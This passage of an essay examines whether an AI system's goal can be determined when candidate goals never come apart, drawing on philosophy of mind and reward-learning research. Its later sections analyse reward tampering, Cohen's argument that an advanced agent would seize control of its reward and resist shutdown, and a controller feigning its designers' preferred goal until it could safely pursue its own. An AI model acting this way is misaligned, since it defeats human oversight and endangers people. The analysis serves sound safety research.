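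Researchers' decisions also affect the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit. The resulting circuits did not all do the same thing, so they were not merely different descriptions of one mechanism.

Two explanations of the same system can differ without conflicting. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit has different interpretations at different levels of detail, and that the complete circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. For example, "it compares the reading with 20" and a full wiring diagram can both be true of one thermostat. When two candidate goals have always coincided, the differences that matter are those where both explanations can't be true, such as whether the thermostat would ignore the lamp or respond to it.

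Experiments on a network's inner workings also rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) lists several for activation patching, a method that replaces part of a network's internal activity and observes the effect on its output. One is that the replacement does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant. This assumption is especially doubtful for an inseparable pair. To find out which candidate a network pursues, the researcher has to make its internal signals for the outcome and the reading differ, which they never did during training. The network's response may reveal the goal behind its ordinary behaviour, or it may come from a circuit that had played no part in that behaviour.

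## Do inseparable candidates count as one goal?

Suppose an investigator has run every feasible test on a system, studied its history and looked inside it, and two candidate goals still fit equally well. The investigator might conclude that the system has one of these goals and that nobody can find out which. This assumes that the candidates are two different goals, and that something makes one of them the system's own. Some philosophers and AI researchers reject the first assumption, and some reject the second. Those who accept both disagree about what makes one candidate, rather than the other, the system's goal.

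### Goals as tools for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming it wants to win than by tracing the currents in its circuits. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe this as one of several levels of explanation, the one people use when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or design.

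If attributing a goal is only a way of making predictions, then two candidates that always lead to the same predictions are one goal under two descriptions. Suppose a tenant thinks the thermostat controls the room's temperature and a flatmate thinks it controls the sensor reading. If neither can reach the sensor, they will always agree about when the boiler will run. Their descriptions seem to differ only in wording, like the same temperature given in Celsius and in kelvin.

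Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, builds a similar idea into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Kosoy wanted to describe agents that care about things they do not directly perceive. For example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may never see the result, but someone could check it. Kosoy contrasts this with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no effect on how the world behaves. An agent with such a reward could never learn to do better, because no action would produce evidence about which actions earn the reward.

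To exclude such rewards, Kosoy first fixes the actions an agent can take and the observations it can receive. Kosoy then defines a state solely by the probability of each sequence of observations under each policy the agent could follow. Two situations with the same probabilities under every policy are the same state and must have the same reward. The reward must also be continuous, and the reward of a chance mixture of states must be the average of their rewards.

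Kosoy proves that for any reward of this kind, the agent could run an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Running the experiment may damage what the agent values. In Kosoy's example, a machine called Clippy wants paperclips in a closed box. It can shape scrap metal with levers on the outside, and it can open a shutter to look in, but opening the shutter makes the manipulators inside move chaotically and ruin the metal, so Clippy has to keep it closed most of the time. Paperclips in the box are still a permissible goal, because looking would reveal whether they were there.

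Suppose a thermostat can only switch a boiler and read a sensor. Two situations would give it the same readings whatever it did with the boiler, but the room is two degrees colder in one of them. In Kosoy's construction these situations are the same state, so no reward can favour the warmer room. The thermostat's goal therefore cannot depend on temperature differences that its readings could never reveal.

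### What a new lamp changes

The tenant now buys a bright lamp and a ladder, and can use them to produce a situation in which the two candidates give different predictions. Yesterday the tenant had no way to do this. If inseparable candidates count as one goal, the thermostat had one candidate goal yesterday and has two today, although nobody has touched it. A heating engineer who already owned a lamp would have counted two yesterday as well.

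One could keep the link between goals and predictions by requiring the predictions to match in every possible environment, instead of every reachable one. Amin and Singh do this when they treat R and αR + c as the same incentives. The number of goals then no longer depends on whether anyone has a lamp. But the temperature and the reading now count as two goals, because lamps are possible, so inseparable candidates no longer always count as one goal.

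Alternatively, we could accept that the number of goals changes. Laudan and Leplin's point that new instruments change what people can observe would then apply to goals as well as theories. One map can show a town as a dot and a more detailed map can show its forty streets, and neither is wrong. This view is consistent, but it makes the number of goals a fact about our descriptions of the thermostat and not about the thermostat itself.

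Kosoy's version partly avoids the difficulty, because its states depend on what the agent can do and observe, not on what an experimenter can. The tenant's lamp adds nothing to the thermostat's observations. A second thermometer wired into the thermostat would add something, and could split one state into several. The old reward gave that state a single number, so it doesn't determine how the rewards for the new states should differ. Kosoy mentions the related problem of translating a reward from one description of the world into another, and avoids it by using rewards that apply to every model with the same actions and observations. That doesn't cover the second thermometer, which changes the observations.

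*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* also gives an example that suggests an agent can care about a difference it could never detect. A robot bodyguard can save a person only by blocking bullets, which will destroy it. If the formal model represents death as a special observation that the robot receives forever afterwards, then all futures after its destruction are the same state, whether the person lives or dies, and the robot cannot prefer the one in which the person lives. Kosoy considers the sacrifice perfectly reasonable and looks for ways to allow it. One is to let the agent go on observing the world as a "ghost" that cannot act, but Kosoy thinks this is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. People who write wills also care about outcomes they will never observe, and we have no difficulty understanding what they want.

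### Goals that never show

A wine glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. It differs from a steel cup because it would break if someone dropped it and the cup wouldn't. In the same way, two thermostats might have different goals because they would behave differently under a lamp, even in a world without lamps. If so, putting them under a lamp would reveal a difference that was already there.

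Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, examines how far this comparison holds. One of his examples, from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. Nothing comes out, and the crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. We can't identify the cat's goal by asking what it would go after if that thing appeared. It would chase a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, which it was not waiting for.

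The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the cat's owner would bring out salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Until then, the cat would still have been waiting for a mouse. Philosophers know this pattern from the study of fragility and similar properties. In an example by C. B. Martin, a device switches off the power whenever a conductor touches a certain wire. The wire is live, but it would never pass a current to anything that touched it.

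Tugby doubts that anyone can repair these tests without making them trivial. We could add "unless something interferes", but if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes "the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't". He therefore explores the idea that a goal is a power, a real property of a system that is directed at an outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs. On this view, the cat would chase the mouse because it has the goal, not the other way around.

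This gives a clear reason to count the temperature and the reading as two goals. A power directed at the temperature is a different property from a power directed at the reading, just as the power to dissolve in water differs from the power to dissolve in acid, even in a sample that is never put in either.

A system may contain nothing that directs it at one candidate and not the other. Suppose a pellet finally lands in the frog's pond and the frog snaps at it. This fits the goal "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly", because the frog got what it was after. It also fits "fly", because the frog may have mistaken the pellet for a fly. A person who bit into a wax apple would spit it out and learn to look more closely, which is good evidence that the person wanted an apple. But if a frog keeps snapping at pellets and cannot learn to avoid them, there may be no further fact about its behaviour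 that would make one description right.

A learning system can have a similar gap. Its signals for the outcome and the reading always agreed during training, so training never favoured any one response to a conflict between them. If someone makes them disagree, the system may follow the reading when the disagreement grows slowly and the outcome when it appears suddenly, or do something that serves neither. In that case, there is no single answer to what the system would pursue if the signals disagreed, although its response to each exact disturbance may be definite.

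A defender of powers could reply that a power's direction does not consist in behaviour, so the frog may be directed at flies even if nothing it would ever do shows this. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye regard dispositions, such as fragility, as relatively uncontroversial, and powers as hypothetical properties that philosophers posit to explain them. This distinction seems to weaken the reply, because a power directed at flies and a power directed at flies-or-pellets would explain the frog's behaviour equally well. Positing a power therefore gives us no way to tell which one the frog has, and little reason to think that it has exactly one of them.

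Another open problem Tugby mentions is whether the theory can handle impossible goals. Someone who spends years trying to square the circle seems to have such a goal, but it is unclear how a power could be directed at something that cannot happen.

The comparison with fragility works best for a simple device like the thermostat, and less well for the frog. Anyone who knows the thermostat's wiring can work out that the boiler would stay off under the lamp, which was true even before the tenant bought a lamp.

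### Several answers at once

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, points out that philosophers who argue over what the frog's inner state represents disagree even about what a successful theory should predict. He concludes that the state has no single content.

Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, because people disagreed for centuries about the age of the Earth. Bergman has a better argument. The frog's ancestors caught flies by catching small dark moving things, and got food by catching flies. Each of these facts helps explain why frogs have the state today, and each sets a standard that the state can meet or fail to meet. Once we have listed all three, we lose no information by not calling one of them "the content". Bergman suggests that all three are contents of the state.

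In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) calls the full set of candidates a state's "indeterminacy profile" and argues that its members explain different things. "There is a speck flitting by" describes what the state indicates most reliably, because almost anything that triggers it is a speck. "There is an insect flitting by" better explains the frog's snap, because insects feed frogs and specks as such do not. The profile therefore explains more than any one member alone.

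A profile also excludes some candidates. Nobody thinks the frog's state represents distant helicopters, and nothing in the frog's history would support this. In 2021 Bergman compared the frog's state to vague words such as "tall", which have no exact meaning but work well enough. He imagined a talking frog that could act on a sentence even if its meaning was unsettled between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". By 2024 he no longer relied on the comparison. A profile is an exact set with definite members, but there is no exact set of acceptable cut-offs for "tall". Bergman thinks the case for indeterminacy is strong enough without the comparison.

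By the same reasoning, a thermostat would have both the temperature and the reading as goals. But Bergman deals only with states that describe the world and sets aside desires and other states that direct action. When the frog meets a pellet, we can say that its state is right about the speck and wrong about the insect. A goal, by contrast, has to rank situations. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees. In one situation the room is at 20 degrees and the reading is 25, and in another the room is at 10 degrees and the reading is 20. A system whose goal is the right temperature ranks the first higher, and one whose goal is the right reading ranks the second higher. Saying that the system has both goals gives no ranking. If we add a rule for weighing one goal against the other, we have described a third candidate, which the evidence supports no better than the first two.

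Bergman argues that human beliefs mostly escape indeterminacy. The frog's state has a narrow range of triggers and one main effect, so several descriptions fit the link between them. A person can come to believe that there is a fly in the kitchen by seeing it, hearing it or being told, and can respond by opening a window, covering the butter or doing nothing. The belief isn't tied to any particular trigger or response, but all its uses require that there actually is a fly in the kitchen. A similar argument might apply to goals. A thermostat that could register that its sensor might be faulty would need separate states for the temperature and the reading, so its goal could involve one and not the other.

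### Does the observer decide?

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a broader conclusion, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask how we could distinguish a goal described by n conditions from a goal with the same conditions and one more. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that several such descriptions can be equally valid if each one predicts well in its own context. A measure of goal-directedness then reflects how well a certain model fits a system, not a property that the system has independently of the model.

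Dennett's idea that a goal attribution only needs to predict successfully can support two claims. If two observers describe a system's goal differently but predict its behavior equally well, we can say that they are describing the same goal, or that no fact makes one description correct. The choice between these claims is partly a choice of words, since neither claim implies that an observer has missed anything about the system.

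Ordinary tests can settle most of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, though. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first and see whether it still runs. Their argument needs cases where no such test exists.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that a network's internals do not directly encode its goal, because many different internals can serve the same goal. But the two tasks used different data, so running a network on examples from both would probably have revealed its task. The programs' failure therefore shows only that a difference can be hard to read from weights.

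A measurement can also depend on a model even when the thing measured does not. Astronomers need a theory of orbits to calculate a star's mass, and a bad theory would give them a wrong figure, but the star would have the same mass even if nobody had a theory.

### Green and grue

We could also accept that the evidence fits both candidates and choose between them on other grounds. People do this whenever they generalise, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". In a common version of his definition, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t.

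Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because it is green and was examined before t. The record therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two claims make conflicting predictions about emeralds dug up after t.

Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. We need a time t to define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue". But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise) would need t to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that the form of a definition cannot show which words are fit for prediction, and proposed that we prefer "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions.

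Goodman's problem affects even the view that goals are indeterminate. Bergman imagines that after time t, a researcher feeds the frog whenever it swallows a pellet. Every meal in the frog's ancestry fits the pattern "an insect before t, or a pellet after t", so this content seems to belong in the profile. "Fly, or pellet that looks like a fly" is even harder to exclude. Bergman includes in the profile any condition that had to hold for the state to relate to the world as it did when frogs succeeded, and since every fly is a fly or a pellet, the longer condition held on every such occasion. To keep out the many grue-like candidates, he suggests requiring natural resemblance to past successes, so the profile has clear limits only if some resemblances are more natural than others.

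David Lewis developed this idea into a general account of properties. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, so green is the more natural property. According to Drobňák (2017), the standard interpretation of Lewis is that a property is more natural the shorter its definition would be in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes how naturalness became central to Lewis's thinking about language in the 1980s. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson says that on the orthodox reading of Lewis, a word means the most natural property that more or less fits how people use it. Weatherson reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this reading.

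### Karl and the seesaw

Lewis sketched a puzzle that shows why an account of goals might also need naturalness, and Williams (2016) worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism*. In it, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up so that he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world.

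But Karl would also hit the seesaw under another interpretation. Suppose he believes that he lives in a bubble a few hundred miles across, where everything behaves normally, and that things are quite different outside it. He wants to be rich in a world with such a bubble and does not care what happens in ordinary worlds.

Some invented numbers show why the two are so hard to separate. Credence here means how likely Karl thinks a situation is.

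| Situation | Credence | Value to Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, Karl hits the seesaw and gets rich | 0.49 | 10 |
| Bubble world, Karl hits the seesaw and gets rich | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ordinary world, Karl does nothing | 0.49 | 0 |
| Bubble world, Karl does nothing | 0.01 | 0 |

On one common theory of rational choice, the value of an action is the average value of the situations in which Karl takes it, weighted by how likely he thinks each is if he takes it. The value of hitting the seesaw is therefore

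(0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0)/0.50 = 9.8

and the value of doing nothing is 0. Now exchange the first two rows, so that the bubble world has the credence of 0.49 and the value of 10. The sum contains the same numbers in a different order, so hitting the seesaw is still worth 9.8.

Williams proves a general version, which groups together all the situations that agree about Karl's direct evidence and direct actions, including those he might have had in other circumstances. Any two interpretations that give each group the same total credence and the same average value will predict the same choices, after any evidence. We can therefore rearrange Karl's beliefs and desires within a group however we like, as long as we preserve that total and average. The edge of the bubble around Karl depends on what counts as direct evidence and action. It might lie at the walls if he is in a windowless room, and much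 farther away if he is looking at the stars.

The simple exchange fails under another theory of choice, causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted. On this theory, Karl calculates an action's value under each background hypothesis (ordinary world or bubble) and weights it by his overall credence in that hypothesis. Before the exchange, hitting the seesaw is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8. Exchanging only the first two rows raises his overall credence in the bubble to 0.50, so hitting is worth 0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 0 = 5. If we exchange the last two rows as well, his credence in the bubble becomes 0.98 and the value returns to 9.8. Williams proves that exchanging whole background hypotheses in this way always preserves the values of the actions.

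The puzzle concerns what people want as well as what they believe. Alice gives money to prevent malaria in places she will never visit. Everything she does would also fit a bubble interpretation, on which she cares only that her bank statements and the charity's reports look right. Williams calls it "astonishingly radical" to accept that no fact settles such questions.

Lewis answered that if two interpretations fit Karl's choices equally well, the correct one attributes the more natural contents to him, and "rich" is more natural than "rich in a bubble". By the same rule, the correct content would be "fly" rather than "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly", and "20 degrees" rather than "20 degrees, or 5 on the far side of the Moon".

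### What does naturalness favour?

The rule works well against artificial rivals but is less helpful with the thermostat, where both candidates are ordinary physical quantities. A typical sensor reading is the resistance of one small piece of material, which has a fairly short description in physical terms. The temperature of the room is an average over the air in a space that people have enclosed with walls and count as one room. If the more natural candidate is the one with the shorter physical definition, it is probably the sensor reading. The same measure seems to favor "small dark moving thing" over "fly", since a definition of "fly" would have to cover a large branch of the evolutionary tree.

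We could use a different measure, on which the concepts of biology or everyday life also count as natural. The room's temperature and the fly might then count as more natural candidates than their rivals. But the choice of measure would then determine the frog's goal, and we would need a reason for the choice that didn't already assume what that goal is.

We also need to know why a system should have the more natural goal. Natural hypotheses may be more likely to be true. If so, we should expect a frog to pursue flies for the same reason that we expect the next emerald to be green. That is a sensible rule for predicting untested behaviour, but further evidence can overturn its predictions. Before anyone tried sucralose, "sweetness" would have looked like a more natural goal for mice than "sweet or high in calories", but the experiments supported the longer description.

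Lewis's constraint is meant both to guide bets about Karl's goal and to be part of what makes it his goal, even when no evidence could ever bear on the question. The main argument for it is that people plainly think about distant stars, and since their choices and evidence alone cannot explain how, something else must. This is a good argument for some further constraint, but it does not show that the constraint is naturalness. Williams is sympathetic to Lewis's strategy but thinks it is much harder to carry out than philosophers have acknowledged. One problem is that the usual method assigns properties to words one at a time, so it is unclear how to apply it to thoughts unless they are built from parts as sentences are, and it would be harder still to apply to a thermostat.

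### Four pairs

The positions differ less than their slogans suggest, as we can see by applying each of them to four pairs of candidates.

| Pair | Same predictions, same goal | Different powers, different goals | No determinate fact | The more natural candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in dollars, reward in cents | One goal | One goal | One goal | One goal |
| Outcome, reading | One goal, until someone can separate them | Two goals, and the system may have either | No fact about which, or both at once | Two goals, and the winner may be the reading |
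| "Fly", "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly" | One goal, until someone brings a pellet | Two goals, and the frog may have either | No fact about which, unless unnatural candidates are excluded | Two goals, and "fly" wins |
| Triangle with equal sides, triangle with equal angles | One goal | One goal | One goal | One goal |

Dollars and cents are only different units for the same reward, and the two kinds of triangle coincide in every possible situation, so positions based on predictions, powers or natural properties give no grounds for distinguishing the candidates in either pair.

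Someone could object that a person might want a triangle with equal sides without realising that its angles would also be equal. Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star who learns from an astronomer that it is Venus. If a goal includes the way someone thinks of it, each example involves two goals, even though they can never have different results. This distinction matters when we explain why a person was surprised, but it would not change what counts as success, since any triangle that satisfies one description satisfies the other.

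Two machines can also pick out equilateral triangles by different methods, one by checking for equal sides and the other by checking for equal angles. If neither checks how many sides a shape has, a diamond with equal sides and unequal angles would reveal which method each one uses. But if the goal is to pick out flat equilateral triangles, both machines share it.

All four positions therefore agree that candidates are one goal if no possible situation separates them. They disagree only about candidates that some possible situation would separate but no feasible one would. No feasible experiment could show which position is right, because all four predict the same behavior in every situation that anyone can bring about. The best answer may depend on the system. A thermostat's wiring determines what it would do under a lamp that nobody owns, which is a reason to count two candidates and to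 say that the thermostat controls its reading. But a frog that would never stop snapping at pellets may contain nothing that makes "fly" a better description of its goal than "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly".

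## Does it matter which goal it is if nothing reachable separates them?

Mistaking one candidate goal for another is harmless only while everyone involved, including the system, stays in situations where the two agree. For example, a tenant who wants a warm flat has little reason to care whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or its own reading. Nothing the tenant can do makes the two differ, so a mistaken belief about the goal never leads to a bad decision. If every inseparable pair were like this, most difficulties in identifying a goal would be harmless in practice.

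### Why a wrong guess can cost nothing

Suppose a designer has to give a new controller for the house either the temperature or the reading as its goal. As long as the two agree in every reachable situation, any plan for running the boiler gets the same total under both, so the designer could choose either.

Researchers who learn rewards from data use the same reasoning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity as harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same results, and examines how much ambiguity different uses of a reward can tolerate. In the notation of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), f(r) is the data that a reward r would produce, so the data cannot separate r1 from r2 if f(r1) = f(r2). Let g(r) be what the designer will compute from the reward,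 such as the best plan. The ambiguity does no harm if

f(r1) = f(r2) implies g(r1) = g(r2)

for all the rewards under consideration. For the controller, f(r) is the behaviour that r produces in a house where no lamp shines on the sensor, and g(r) is the best plan in the house where the controller will run. If someone in that house can warm the sensor separately, two rewards with the same f can have different g, and the coin toss is no longer safe.

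### When the reachable set grows

A small addition to the reachable set can cause a large loss if the system plans, because it will look for the best situation it can reach and may then stay there. The loss is likely to be small if the system enters the new situation only occasionally and by accident.

Suppose an hour at 20 degrees earns 1 point and the fuel to heat the house subtracts 0.3 points an hour. A controller with either goal heats the house, for a net 0.7 points an hour. Then an electrician connects the controller to a small pad that warms only the sensor and subtracts 0.01 points an hour. A controller whose goal is the temperature keeps heating the house. One whose goal is the reading switches to the pad, because that earns 0.99 points an hour, and the house gets cold.

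### What a test is worth

The designer may be able to pay for a separating test before this happens. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the two goals will lead to different actions, and an even chance that the designer has assumed the wrong one. The probability of a costly mistake is then p = 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. If the mistake would cost L = 1,000, the expected loss is p·L = 20. Building the test now costs c = 15, so it saves 5 on average.

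This assumes that the test is decisive and that the designer can avoid the whole loss after learning the answer. A test that reveals a wrong guess only 70% of the time prevents an average loss of 14, which is less than the test costs. Even a perfect test saves only 10, again less than it costs, if the designer can then avoid only half the loss. If the two goals could diverge only through a change in the laws of nature, p is practically zero and the money is better spent elsewhere.

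Waiting can reduce the average cost further, to 0.6, if the designer will certainly get a warning before the two goals lead to different behavior, with enough time to run the test and correct the controller. The test is then necessary in only 4% of cases. With these numbers, waiting is still better than testing now if the warning arrives in time in at least 26% of the cases where the goals diverge. But a designer should not count on a warning if the system itself might cause the goals to diverge.

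### The system's own reach

The loss depends on what the system can do as well as what the testers can do. For example, a program might control the pressure in an industrial boiler. To find out whether its goal is safe pressure or a safe gauge reading, the testers would have to let it alter the gauge while the boiler was running. No responsible operator would allow this, because it could kill someone. But if the gauge has a network connection, the program may be able to change the gauge's calibration during normal operation. In the exact test for linear systems, the matrix B should therefore include the system's own inputs as well as the testers'.

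Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this kind of reach in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A reinforcement learner's reward usually comes from a program that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. The learner might alter the program or falsify the information. By their definition, the learner has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes.

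They draw these possibilities as causal diagrams. If no chain of arrows leads from the learner's actions through an event to its reward, the learner has no such reason to cause the event. A chain shows only that a reason may exist. The method can therefore rule out a danger, provided the diagram has no missing arrows. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets players run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable player could use it to set the score directly. A diagram based on the game's rules would omit the arrow from those moves to the score.

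Everitt and colleagues also mention a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. Food and pleasure usually come together for a rat, but the button separated them by giving pleasure without food. The rats pressed it so persistently that they neglected to eat and sleep.

### The message and what it was about

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced learner would have a reason to separate such a pair of goals deliberately. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a computer reads the number from the picture, and the learner receives it as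 reward. The designers hope the learner will improve the world.

The argument assumes that the learner can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can. It could hypothesize that reward equals the number on the box, or that reward equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever blocked the camera, both hypotheses fit the learner's whole history.

It also assumes that the learner plans rationally under uncertainty, investigating a question when the answer is worth more than what it gives up to get it, and that the learner has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen accepts that the second assumption can fail. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "I get reward for winning" would be far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that records its wins. But a system that works in the wider world needs to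 model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

The next premise is that experiments take little effort. The learner could briefly hold a card with a different number in front of the camera. If the reward follows the card, the box hypothesis is false. The camera hypothesis will always survive this experiment because of how the designers built the equipment. The experiment can show only what produces the reward, not what the designers meant it to stand for. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the message itself was what mattered.

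The learner faces the same kind of calculation as the designer who was thinking of buying a test. Suppose improving the world earns it 0.6 points a step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and the experiment costs 5 points in lost work. If it gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, the expected gain over N further steps is

0.1 × (1 − 0.6) × N = 0.04N

The experiment is worthwhile if the learner cares about more than 125 steps. If the learner gives the camera hypothesis only a one-in-a-billion chance, as the chess program might, it would have to care about more than 12.5 billion steps.

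Tampering with a camera is far from a catastrophe, and people would probably switch the agent off. The two remaining premises concern whether the agent could prevent that. The first is that an agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to secure control over its reward, unless we can find a theoretical reason why not. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, such as us, in a contest it could win. Cohen argues that it would then keep using resources to protect its reward, even to raise the probability of full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, leaving people without the energy they need to grow food.

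### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Cohen argues that showing the learner the card during training, and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false, would still leave a rival goal that fits equally well: "the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button". This rival is more contrived, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such exceptions could make a learner dismiss it from the start.

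A more basic objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. Reinforcement learning can work even if the system doesn't pursue reward. In the interview, one of the hosts compares it to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, which works without any dog knowing about the selection.

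Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a model of the world for planning, so it doesn't cover systems that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. In a discussion under *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, one commenter points out that the tree search in some game-playing programs maximises reward directly. AIXI, an idealised learner that no computer could run, does too, and Turner agrees that this is true in theory.

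Cohen's fullest reply is in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The example is a system that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must use the score in the early rounds to find out what counts as success, and then do whatever raises the score. Cohen concludes that any system that does well at many such tasks must be deliberately optimising reward.

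Critics point out that people don't generally try to maximise the dopamine that reinforces their own behaviour. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, so they are not pure reinforcement learners. Critics also point out that people evolved through selection for offspring without making offspring their only aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only through real lives, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world can train on situations that have never happened.

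The video-game argument gives good reason to think that a versatile system must treat reward as evidence about its task. It does not establish that the system would take the reward without doing the task, because in those games a high score and success always occur together. A student can use exam marks to work out what a teacher wants and still be unwilling to forge them. Practice on imagined situations would favour reward-seeking only if some of those situations offered reward without the task being done and the training counted that reward. Both goals therefore remain possible, and experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues, which set the grader's wishes against other people's, are better evidence than either argument.

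Cohen assigns each way of escaping the conclusion a probability that is meant to be generous, and still estimates at least a 39% chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. That figure combines personal judgements, and anyone who finds Turner's objection more persuasive than Cohen does will get a lower one.

### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

A learner that tried to pursue what its reward stood for would still have a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot sees only this observed reward, but its designers care about the true reward. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best possible policy would.

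They prove that if any pattern of true rewards and errors is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which good and bad are exchanged, but the sensor's errors make the observed rewards the same. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. These are the true rewards in one world and are reversed in the other. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, it earns x per step in the first world and 1 − x in the second. It could have earned 1 per step in either, so its regret per step is at least a half in one of them.

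Milder assumptions do not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states have false rewards, the robot can go anywhere and stay there, and good states are plentiful. A robot that forms rational beliefs about the true reward and tries to maximise it can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the average regret is 0.9. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the related point that when reward depends on a hidden state, the problem can be unlearnable even if no mistake is irreversible.

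Independent sources of information can restore a guarantee. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is wrong, it has nothing to check it against. For example, a robot might observe a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and know that its information is unreliable in at most one of the two places.

| What the robot can learn | In the kitchen | In the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
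|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward of its current place | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| The rewards of both places | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

When the robot can ask about both rewards from both places and gets the same answers, those answers can be wrong only if both places are unreliable. If the answers differed, the robot could not tell which place was wrong, but a third place would settle it by majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are unreliable, the robot can learn the true reward of every state it can ask about from more than 2q states, or from one state it knows to be safe. If this holds for every state and the robot can always get from any state to any other, its average regret falls to zero in the long run.

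Cohen doubts that richer information solves the problem for very advanced systems. A human evaluator might approve a plan without noticing that it starts other programs, and those programs might then control what the evaluator sees. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a limit on how many sources can be wrong, because a system that could corrupt them all would break that assumption. For this purpose, sources are independent only if the system cannot easily affect many of them together.

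### Different ends, same preparations

Two clearly different goals may call for the same behaviour for a long time. Suppose one person wants to open a bakery and another wants to sail around the world. Both may spend years working, saving and learning to keep accounts. Saving is especially weak evidence of what either person plans to do, because money can buy so many things, while buying an oven would be much stronger evidence.

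Widely shared steps also make up a large part of what an observer sees. Suppose ten people have ten different aims, and each takes a job and does one other thing that only their own aim requires. The observer records twenty steps of eleven different kinds, and ten of those twenty are taking a job.

In the same way, a capable controller would seek fuel, electricity and knowledge of how its sensor works whether its goal was to control the temperature or the sensor's reading. If it knew that its designers preferred the other goal, it would also have a reason to act on that goal until it could safely pursue its own. A long record of good behaviour may therefore be only weak evidence about its final goal.

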